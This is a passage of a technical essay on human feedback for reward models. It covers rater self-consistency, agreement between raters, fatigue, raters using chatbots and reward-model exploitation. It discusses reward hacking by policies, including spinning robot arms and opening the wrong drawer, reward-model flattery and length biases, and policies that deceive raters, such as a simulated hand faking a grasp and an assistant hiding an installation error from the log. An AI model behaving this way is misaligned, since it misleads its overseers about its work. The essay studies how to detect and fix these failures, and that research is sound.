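The trial can't show which of the four additions helped. The replays may have given people more information, or the messages may have kept them alert. The charts may have given them a simple rule, such as always voting against the more unusual movement, which would raise consistency without improving judgment. The order of the pairs may also have made the test easier. The full system began with clearly different movements, and these early pairs had more chances to be repeated because a pair from the first batch could come up in any of the ten checks. The researchers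 did not train a reward model on the votes, so the trial doesn't show whether the votes would have produced a better robot.

### What the scores imply about errors

Suppose a rater has a fixed preference on every pair, must choose one of two answers, and votes against that preference with probability $e$, independently each time. The rater repeats an answer by being right twice or wrong twice, so self-consistency is

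$$s = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \quad\text{which gives}\quad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}$$

A score of 0.79 then implies an error rate of about 12%, and 0.89 implies about 6%. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues allow for raters answering at random 10% of the time, which would make 5% of answers wrong on the most obvious pairs.

The formula assumes that every pair is equally difficult, which is unlikely. If a rater instead guesses on 42% of pairs and never errs on the rest, self-consistency is still 0.79, because half of the guesses match when the pairs are repeated, but the rater chooses wrongly on 21% of pairs, not 12%. At a self-consistency of 0.89, the error rate is 11% instead of 6%. However, if the two options in the guessed pairs are equally good, neither answer is wrong.

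Some repeats in the trial came soon after the first showing, so raters may have repeated answers from memory and looked more reliable than they were. A rater who can't see grip force will also misjudge the same pair in the same way every time and still get a perfect score. The formula can also underrate people, because it counts a changed answer as an error even when the rater changed it for good reason after learning something about the task.

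The *FARPLS* system stored each vote as 0, 0.5 or 1, which implies that raters could call a pair equal. A change from "equal" to "left" is smaller than one from "right" to "left", but both lower the consistency score.

Ten repeats are also too few to judge one rater's consistency. A rater whose true self-consistency is 0.79 has about a one in seven chance of repeating their earlier answer on six or fewer of the ten. A team that dismissed people for scoring 0.6 or lower would therefore lose many average raters.

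Were the more consistent votes worth the extra time? Information theory measures how far an answer settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, with 1 bit for a perfectly reliable answer and 0 for a coin toss:

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

With error rates of 12% on the plain interface and 6% on the full system, a vote carries about 0.47 and 0.68 bits of information, respectively. That is over 40% more per vote on the full system, but each vote also took 39% longer, so raters supplied about 2.4 bits a minute on the plain interface and 2.5 on the full system. The rates are also about even if we assume that raters guess on some pairs. If rater time is the main constraint, the full system was therefore about as efficient as the plain interface. It would have a clearer advantage if new pairs were scarce or expensive to produce.

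### Agreement between raters of text

Studies of text more often report inter-rater agreement, which is different from self-consistency. Hostettler's viewers split almost evenly between slow and fast robot arms. If each viewer had a firm preference, each would be perfectly self-consistent, but two viewers picked at random would agree only about half the time.

Self-consistency and agreement between raters are still useful together. If all raters had the same preferences and made independent errors at the same rate, two raters would agree as often as one rater agrees with themselves. If raters agree with each other less often than with themselves on the same pairs, the gap suggests that they want different things, and making them more careful won't close it.

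The early figures on agreement between raters of text come from OpenAI. Stiennon and colleagues measured it for summaries, excluding cases where a rater had no preference. Ouyang and colleagues measured it for answers to varied prompts, both among the raters who supplied their training data and among a separate group hired to test the results. The separate group agreed with one another more often, although only the training raters had passed a screening test.

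More recent studies use harder or more personal material. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Of the three, only *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports self-consistency. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, where only one answer in each pair drew on their personal details, and judged the same pairs again three days later.

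| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Agreement between two raters | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Agreement between two raters | 73% (training raters), 77% (separate group) |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | Agreement between two experts | 71% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Agreement between two people, with ties | 44% identical, 90% not opposed |
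| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Self-consistency after three days | 68% |

The gap between the 68% for text and the 79% and 89% for robot videos doesn't show that text is harder to judge consistently, because the studies used different people and tasks. Raters also saw the repeated robot videos within the same session, when they could still remember their answers, and the text study counted a move from a preference to a tie as a change. Strong preferences stayed the same 74% of the time, compared with 59% for slight ones.

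In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the two raters gave identical answers on fewer than half the pairs but chose opposite sides on only a tenth, mostly because of ties. Reporting only the rate of identical answers makes the raters look very unreliable. The rate of opposite choices can also mislead on its own, because indecisive raters can do very well on it.

Unanimous agreement also becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five people who labelled a conversation turn agreed only about 25% of the time. Experts like those who judged the research reports would all agree on only about 39% of pairs if they worked in groups of five and their disagreements were independent. The conversation study also offered more than two labels, which makes unanimous agreement even less likely.

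Agreement between raters can also mislead when a team uses it to judge a reward model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the experts' 71% agreement rate as a practical upper limit on how accurately a model trained on their votes can predict them, but the real limit is probably higher. If each expert departs from the typical view 17% of the time, independently of the others, two experts agree 71% of the time, but a model that has learned the typical view predicts 83% of individual votes.

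### Do raters speed up because they learn or because they tire?

People in both groups of the *FARPLS* trial answered faster as the session went on. The researchers took this as a sign that people were getting used to the task and to their own criteria. But people also answer faster when they are tired and have stopped looking closely. We can't tell which explanation is right from the reported consistency scores, because they are averages over the whole session.

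There is some evidence that people learn as they label text. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people look for manipulation techniques in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again. The average time per text fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes. Experts also wrote down more consequences of the manipulation the second time, 3.27 per text instead of 2.28, so they don't seem to have saved time by being less thorough. Seeing the same texts again may explain some of the gain, although people also got faster on the new texts in between. Agreement between the labellers hardly changed, and the study had no correct answers to check the labels against.

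Speed alone is a poor sign of fatigue. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that their students sped up most early on, while agreement was still high, and that agreement dropped sharply after their speed had levelled off.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) is a rare study that directly measures how the quality of text preference comparisons changes within a session. People choosing between two answers took about 45 seconds per pair, and the quality of their work fell by 0.08 an hour. Those using a five-point scale took 53 seconds, and quality fell by 0.06 an hour. This is weak evidence, since each group had only five people and the study proposed its own third format, which came out best.

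A team could use repeated pairs to tell learning from fatigue, for instance by showing some pairs twice in the first half hour and others twice in the last, with the same number of pairs between repeats. Raters should be more consistent in the last half hour if they are learning and less consistent if they are tiring. Mixing in a few easy pairs would help, because mistakes on those are more likely to come from inattention than from real doubt.

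### Raters who pass the work to a chatbot

A rater can also avoid the effort altogether. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose.

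Estimates of how many crowdworkers use language models to do their tasks vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used one for a summarizing task. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reported suspected use by over 80% of Mechanical Turk participants in surveys run in mid-2025, but by under 10% on Prolific, another recruitment platform. Both studies looked for AI in written answers, so neither shows how often people ask a chatbot which of two samples to choose. The temptation to do so is greater with two long answers, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than with two-second robot clips, which take less time to judge than to pass on.

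Consistency checks are badly suited to catching raters who use chatbots. They will catch a rater who chooses at random, whose answers to repeated pairs will match only about half the time. But a rater who deliberately picks the worse answer every time can be perfectly self-consistent, and only a comparison with other raters will reveal them. Chatbot votes may pass both tests. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two language models gave the same verdict on 82% of pairs, compared with 44% for two people. A sudden rise in agreement between raters could therefore mean that several have started to use similar chatbots.

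The reward model would then learn a chatbot's preferences instead of people's. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model predicted people's strong preferences correctly only about 60% of the time, and the automatic judges favoured personalised answers much more often than people did.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes detecting cheating by comparing raters' answers with one another. This can catch simple forms of cheating, but it may take many independently verified answers to catch raters who look at the task before deciding whether to cheat. Some teams openly allow AI help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) let its human raters use language models while checking answers, so the team at least knew that the votes could reflect AI help.

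### Why informative pairs are often hard to judge

Developers often choose pairs whose outcome the reward model can't predict, because a predictable vote adds little information. A vote can be unpredictable because the rater finds the choice hard or because the team doesn't know what the rater values. Suppose a team thinks a rater is equally likely to care more about speed or about gentleness, and one pair shows a fast, rough movement and a slow, gentle one. A rater who values speed picks the fast one 95% of the time, and a rater who values gentleness picks it 5% of the time. The team can't predict the vote, but the rater finds the choice easy, and a single vote changes the odds on which one the rater values from even to 19 to 1.

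Another pair shows two almost identical movements. Either kind of rater would pick each one half the time, so the team can't predict this vote either, and they learn nothing from it. Christiano and colleagues' method, which looks for pairs on which reward models disagree, should favour the first pair, but models trained on little data also disagree by chance about pairs whose movements nobody could tell apart.

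The pairs worth asking about tend to get harder to judge as training goes on. The reward model learns the obvious differences first, leaving the finer trade-offs, and the policy improves, so both samples are likely to be good in similar ways. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing a human-written summary with one from a model trained only to imitate such summaries. Agreement dropped to about 65% when both summaries came from the same policy trained on human feedback.

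A hard pair can lose its theoretical advantage if raters make too many mistakes on it. In the example above, a vote with a 5% chance of error moved the odds to 19 to 1. A vote with a 40% chance of error moves them only to 1.5 to 1, so one side would need a lead of about seven such votes to reach similar odds. Methods that choose pairs by how much a perfect rater's answer would reveal don't account for these mistakes.

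### Comparing the remedies

Choosing pairs more carefully reduces the number of votes needed, but it can fill a session with difficult choices. The *FARPLS* system mixed hard and easy pairs, and its users said this made the workload more manageable. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that considers both the information gained and the user's experience when choosing which robot movements to show. People found it more intuitive and easier to use than earlier methods. Giving up some theoretical efficiency is worthwhile if it keeps raters attentive.

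Rating each item requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair. The 30 movements in the *FARPLS* trial made 435 possible pairs but would have needed only 30 ratings. Each rating may not be faster than a comparison, though. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters typically took between 12 and 46 seconds to rate a painting and between 21 and 28 seconds to compare two. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time among eight people judging image captions, but reports better agreement for comparisons. Ratings also have the problem of drifting scales, which led OpenAI's first text team to abandon them.

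Rating several samples side by side is a possible compromise. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) tested this on translations and found that showing two at once cut the average time per translation. Showing more did not cut it further, but three gave the best balance of speed and score stability. This may not carry over to robot videos, since a person can't watch three clips closely at once.

Much of raters' inconsistency may come from guessing on pairs they can't tell apart, and an "equal" option lets them avoid guessing. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose it for 18% of the judgments that the researchers kept. "Cannot compare" should be a separate button, because an "equal" label trains the reward model to give both items similar scores, while a rater who couldn't see what happened has given no evidence about what the scores should be. Bored raters may overuse either option, so a team should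 track how often each person chooses each one and include some pairs with an obvious winner.

Repeated pairs are good for measuring a group's consistency, but it is less clear how to use the result. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing the raters who agreed least with others did not improve their reward model, and that less confident votes were still worth including. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only strong preferences, because the slight ones changed so often. That gives cleaner data but removes many of the close cases that a reward model needs to learn. Another option is to collect more votes on each pair. Taking the most common of three votes raised the summary raters' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually preferred to collect votes on new pairs instead.

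Breaks are a sensible remedy for boredom, but long gaps may let raters' criteria drift. The raters of paintings rested for two days between the two phases, while Abdulmumin and colleagues found lower agreement when people labelled the same item days apart. Reviewing a few agreed examples after each break might help. Discussion can help. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, though that figure no longer measures independent judgment. Formal training is less dependable, and training in regret had no clear benefit when raters moved from the van game to another game.

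Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour rather than per comparison, which removes one reason to rush. Hourly pay doesn't stop raters from using a chatbot to do the work. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no sign of it in that group, but there had been little to begin with. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

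Checks also take time away from new comparisons. Ten repeats take a rater of robot clips two or three minutes, but would take McAleese and colleagues' code reviewers more than eight hours. For work that slow, it makes more sense to give many raters a few repeats each and pool the results.

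## Checking whether the policy exploits the reward model

Careful, consistent votes cover only the samples that raters saw. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, so it can find behaviour that scores highly but that any rater would reject on sight, such as a robot arm that spins in circles instead of reaching for its target. New votes on this behaviour will correct the reward model. Other behaviour also fools the raters, like the simulated hand that only appears to hold an object, and it needs a different remedy because raters will repeat their mistake when they vote again.

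### Situations that no rater has judged

As a policy improves, it reaches situations that no rater has judged. The reward model's scores there are little better than guesses, and training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour that the reward model overrates.

The policy exploited the reward model on Pong when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. It sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The comparisons came from a program that used the game's own score, so careless raters can't explain the result. Early clips probably showed plenty of missed balls and no such volleys, so the reward model could learn from them that missing is bad, but not that a volley should lead to a point.

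Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested the same weakness with finished reward models in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They first trained policies on nine games while collecting new comparisons, again mostly from a program. Then they froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. This did not significantly help on any game, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did much worse than policies trained with fresh comparisons, and the reward model's score climbed while the game score collapsed. With fresh comparisons, any such drops were temporary, because new comparisons can penalize an exploit as soon as it appears in the clips.

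Some policies trained on human votes in the same study failed for another reason. Raters favoured clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the policy got stuck repeating fruitless moves. The reward model had learned what raters favoured, so more votes of the same kind would not have helped.

### Features that only happen to go with success

A reward model can also learn to reward features that accompany good behaviour but don't make it good. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this on three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. A program that knew the true reward supplied 52,326 comparisons for each task, far more than most teams could collect from people. The table shows how well the reward model predicted votes on new pairs, and how often policies succeeded when trained on the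 learned reward and on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | Folding the arm and spinning it |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | Moving the spoon towards and behind the head |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | Turning the end of the arm in circles |

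In a simplified version of the feeding error, let $x$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward is $-|x|$, which is highest at the mouth. Nearly all the recorded movements approached from the front, where $-|x|$ equals $-x$, and the reward model learned something close to $-x$. When the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 but the learned reward is about +20, higher than for feeding the patient.

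The arm's spinning came from a much weaker pattern in the training data, where faster joints went with slightly higher rewards. The reward model therefore gave speed a small positive weight. None of the recorded arms spun very fast, but the policy could, and at high enough speeds the speed term outweighed the rest of the reward. The spinning policy averaged 45.0 on the learned reward, while the policy that reached the target averaged only 3.4.

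The reward model's high accuracy on new pairs did not reveal the problem, because those pairs showed the same kinds of movement as the training pairs. When Tien and colleagues had the program make mistakes like those people make, for instance by reversing 10% of its preferences, accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. Policies also got much worse when the reward model lacked relevant inputs. A feeding policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's input included the food, but only 4% when it did not, because the robot then brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A reward model without that input can't learn to penalize dropping the food, even though a rater would see it fall.

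### Length, flattery and stock phrasing

In text, the incidental features are mostly wording and layout. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five text reward models, four at or near the top of a public ranking and one older model. They tested for length bias with school mathematics questions, where a longer answer can be just as correct. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the originals.

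The older model did no better than chance when the right and wrong answers were of similar length, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one because it was responding to length. Several newer models had the opposite fault and were worse at identifying a correct answer once it was padded. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

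All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also tended to agree with the user, a simple form of flattery. When Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model could answer correctly, between 24% and 63% of each model's choices followed the suggestion.

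Stock phrasing can raise scores too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features reward models can favour, and also studies bold text and paragraph count. Fein and colleagues found that scores varied with how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's writing. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

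These tests show flaws that a policy could use, but Fein and colleagues did not train a policy to see which ones it would find. Exploits are also harder to identify in text than in Pong. Nobody would vote for an endless volley, but the raters described earlier favoured longer answers up to a point and missed more errors in assertive ones. A reward model that favours moderate length may therefore be predicting their votes correctly. The policy exploits the reward model only when it pads or flatters so heavily that raters would choose the other answer.

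### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far they could optimise a policy against a flawed reward model before the policy's true quality fell. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

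They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. To measure how far a policy had moved, they used the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the log ratio in the drift penalty. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed

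$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how steeply quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon exploitation cancels the gain. Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25. Choosing the best of about 150 answers gives a $d$ of 2 and a gain of 1.0, the highest possible. Choosing the best of about 22,000 gives a $d$ of 3 and a gain of only 0.75, even though the small reward model scores the chosen answer higher.

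The best-of-$n$ formula, fitted to values of $n$ up to 1,000, predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat guessing. Larger policies did not over-optimise more. These models are old, and the gold model is itself flawed. The curve therefore shows how a small reward model departs from a large one, but does not measure how either departs from human preferences.

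The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality.

More recent work asks how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

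$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons therefore raises the ceiling by only about 12% and lets the divergence grow by about 2.3 before further drift stops helping. However, the proof assumes that the team chooses the pairs without knowing anything about which answers are good. Comparisons collected during training break this assumption, because they come from a policy that has already improved. The result is a reason to doubt the value of one huge batch, but it doesn't limit what fresh comparisons can do.

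### Automated judges of robots and text

Developers now also use general vision-language models, which take in images and text, to score robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 real-robot episodes with human-checked progress scores from 1 to 5. The most accurate was RoboReward 8B, which the team had trained for this purpose, with an average error of 0.67 points. The average error was 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics.

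They then trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward and measured its success over 20 trials per task.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The better judge produced the better policy on both tasks, though RoboReward and the person were two trials apart on the drawer task. Newer general models may well be more accurate, but a model that is accurate on average can still make errors that a policy exploits.

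Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *CriticHack*. In their main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. They trained one set of policies on scores from Robometer, another reward model for robots, and a second set on the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task.

| | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
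|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% |
| After training on Robometer | 27% | 25% |
| After training on the simulator's record | 31% | 16% |

Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer attempts only 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A team that checked only the success rate and the usual accuracy test would have missed this weakness. The success rate improved steadily, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. The problem carried over to a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% with Robometer but only to 10% with the simulator's record. RoboReward 8B also led to more wrong-drawer failures in simulation.

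To explain this, Luo and colleagues use the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty of weight $\beta$. It makes each attempt $\tau$ more or less common according to its score:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Before training, Robometer gave an average score of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 to all attempts together. If every attempt had its group's average score and $\beta$ were 0.5, the formula would raise the share of successes from 17% to 30% and the share of wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, both at the expense of low-scoring failures. Wrong-drawer attempts can become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they score higher than the average of the attempts they can replace.

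In more extreme cases, the policy never learns the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a nut-assembly policy that earned more and more reward from a vision-language model without ever succeeding, because the model often gave rewards before the task was complete.

Automated judges can also be inconsistent when the policy isn't exploiting them. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept the robot's behaviour fixed and reworded the instruction without changing its meaning. Under the largest rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the same behaviour a success under one wording and a failure under another in 61% of cases, compared with 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11% for RoboReward 8B. A robot can't choose how people word its instructions, so this inconsistency is mainly noise, but consistent effects of wording could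 still influence what the policy learns.

The earlier studies of language models as judges of text also found their verdicts unreliable, for instance when two summaries swapped places. These studies did not train a policy against the judge, so they don't show which errors a policy would exploit. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 ways of judging robots and found that judgments generally become less trustworthy as they require fewer resources and are made more often. The same trade-off probably applies to judging text.

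### What the remedies achieve and cost

The evidence for collecting fresh comparisons during training is strongest in games, where Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploits only with frozen reward models. None of the text studies here tested fresh comparisons against the same number collected in advance. The cost depends on the task. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of game clips cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. If each comparison took 50 minutes, as the code reviews described earlier did, 5,000 would take more than 4,000 hours. Christiano and colleagues also asked for fewer comparisons as training went on, which saves money but gives exploits that appear late more time to grow.

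Ensembles combine several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. The 2017 team averaged the scores of its three reward models. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing pairs to compare by how much an ensemble's models disagreed worked no better than choosing at random and slowed down the reward model's updates. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the models share. On the same starting policy, Robometer scored wrong-drawer attempts at 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, and RoboReward 8B scored them at 0.95, compared with 0.79. The average of the two would still put the wrong drawer well above the rest, so training on it should make that failure more common. The text reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also shared errors, including a preference for direct wrong answers. Each extra model adds computation to training and scoring.

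Penalties for drifting from the starting model need no extra votes, but they only limit the damage and don't correct the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked like stopping early and brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. On the drawer task, gentler training only slowed the rise in wrong-drawer failures. Tien and colleagues penalised robots for leaving the range of behaviour in the comparisons, and the policies did even worse because they could exploit the penalty too. A penalty also helps only if the starting model is worth staying close to, which is usually true of a language model but wasn't of the untrained robots of 2017.

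Researchers can also repair the reward model directly. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues returned every object the instruction didn't mention to its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images instead. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and wrong-drawer failures rose only from 14% to 16%. This method requires a simulator during training, though the resulting policies also did better on the physical robot. In a similar repair for text, Fein and colleagues compared the reward model's internal activity on padded and short correct answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed it before the model produced a score. In the older model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The method worked less well for flattery, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing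 agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

Held-out human checks don't change the reward model, but they show whether the other remedies are working. They have to use the current policy's behaviour, because Tien and colleagues learned almost nothing from accuracy on old pairs. A check before training can help too. Luo and colleagues labelled between 120 and 512 attempts by the starting policy, whereas a full training run would have required labelling 5,040. They predicted trouble if the wrong-object failures scored higher than the attempts they could replace. The prediction held in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the nine before training. A team could label padded, flattering and wrong text answers from its starting policy in the same way, although nobody in these studies tried it.

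### Finding where the scores and the votes part

During training, the most useful check is to plot the reward model's view of the policy against people's:

1. Save the policy at regular intervals and run each version on tasks kept out of training.
2. Pair each result with the starting policy's result on the same task, put them in random order and ask raters who supplied none of the training votes to choose.
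3. Use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the reward model's scores for the same pairs into a predicted share of votes.
4. Plot the predicted and actual shares against the policy's distance from the starting model.

The results of an imaginary run might look like this:

| KL divergence | Predicted share of votes | Actual share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 62% |
| 4 | 78% | 70% |
| 9 | 88% | 69% |
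| 16 | 94% | 58% |

The gap at 4 is not worrying, because any noisy score overstates the quality of the samples it ranks highest, some of which got there by luck. If the score is true quality plus independent noise and both vary equally, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. A gap becomes a warning sign when people's votes level off or fall while the predicted share keeps climbing. With 400 comparisons for each version, each actual share has a margin of about ±5 percentage points, so the change from 70% to 69% could be chance, while the drop to 58% is clear. Four hundred comparisons take less than half an hour for short robot clips but more than 300 hours for code reviews of 50 minutes each. Robotics teams with a simulator can often plot the true success rate instead, as Ibarz and colleagues did with the game score.

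An exploit that grows alongside real improvement may not show up in the total share of votes. On the drawer task, raters might well have preferred the trained policy overall because it opened the right drawer more often. Raters should therefore also record what went wrong in each failure, so that the team can plot wrong drawers, padded answers and false agreement separately.

Once the reward model's scores and human ratings diverge, the team should go back to the last policy checkpoint before the divergence and look at the samples that the reward model has overrated most. New human comparisons between those samples and ordinary good ones give the reward model information its training data lacked. Policy training can then resume with the corrected reward model. The team should repeat the check soon afterwards, because the policy may find another exploit.

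## Checking whether the policy misleads the rater

New votes can't correct a failure that fools the raters. In an early example that OpenAI described in 2017, raters watched videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth, which fixed this particular problem. They didn't report how often raters were fooled or how much the lines improved their judgments, so the case shows that a policy can mislead raters but not how common this is.

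### Why the robot needed no intent

Ordinary trial and error can produce a policy that misleads raters, without any plan to do so. Suppose that early in training, 1 attempt in 100 grasps the object by luck and 10 in 100 leave the hand in front of it. If raters can't tell the two apart, the reward model learns to give both the same high score, and training makes both more common. The formula given earlier for the best policy under a drift penalty multiplies both shares by the same factor, so false grasps still outnumber real ones by ten to one. A false grasp is probably also easier to repeat, because the hand only has to reach the right place.

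The robot can learn this behaviour without representing the camera or the rater. A program that judged the same images and made the same mistake would have trained the robot to do the same thing.

### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a mathematical theory of this problem. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads only the log. The assistant first installs graphics card drivers, then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the card. If the CUDA installation fails, the log normally shows an error, but the assistant can add a command that hides it.

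If only the drivers appear in the log, the rater therefore can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the first step or tried the second, failed and hid the error. Suppose the rater considers these equally likely and gives the log the average of their values, (1 − 5)/2 = −2.

| What happened after the drivers | What appears in the log | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
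| CUDA failed, error visible | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | One success | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant stopped | One success | 1 | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an assistant that leaves errors visible earns (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average. An assistant that hides them earns (11 − 5)/2 = 3.0, because the rater would dislike a hidden error more than a visible one. But the second assistant appears to the rater to earn (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so training on the rater's votes favours hiding errors, even though the rater suspects a hidden error half the time. Hiding errors would look worse than showing them only if the rater suspected a hidden error more than five times in six.

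In general, let $s$ be everything that happened, $o(s)$ the part the rater sees, and $G(s)$ the true value of what happened. The rater has a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about which events could lie behind the view, and judges it by its expected value:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

The rater votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using these apparent values. Standard RLHF treats the votes as if the rater had seen everything, so with unlimited votes it learns the apparent values and gives the highest score to the policy that looks best to the rater.

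Lang and colleagues define two failures, both measured against the policy that is truly best. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better than the best one, and the rater overestimates it by more on average than they overestimate the best one. For example, hiding errors raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5. In *overjustification*, the rater underestimates the policy by less than they underestimate the best one, but the policy is truly worse because it sacrifices too much to look good. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

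The same example produces overjustification if CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a log mentioning only the drivers hides an error. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but this rater estimates it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with errors visible is worth −2.5, and the rater estimates it correctly, which is the highest estimate for any available policy. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the log then shows the rater that no error is hidden. Making raters more suspicious can replace one failure with the other.

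Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the best-looking policy and the truly best policy come apart. Let $J$ be a policy's average true value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value, $E^+$ the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

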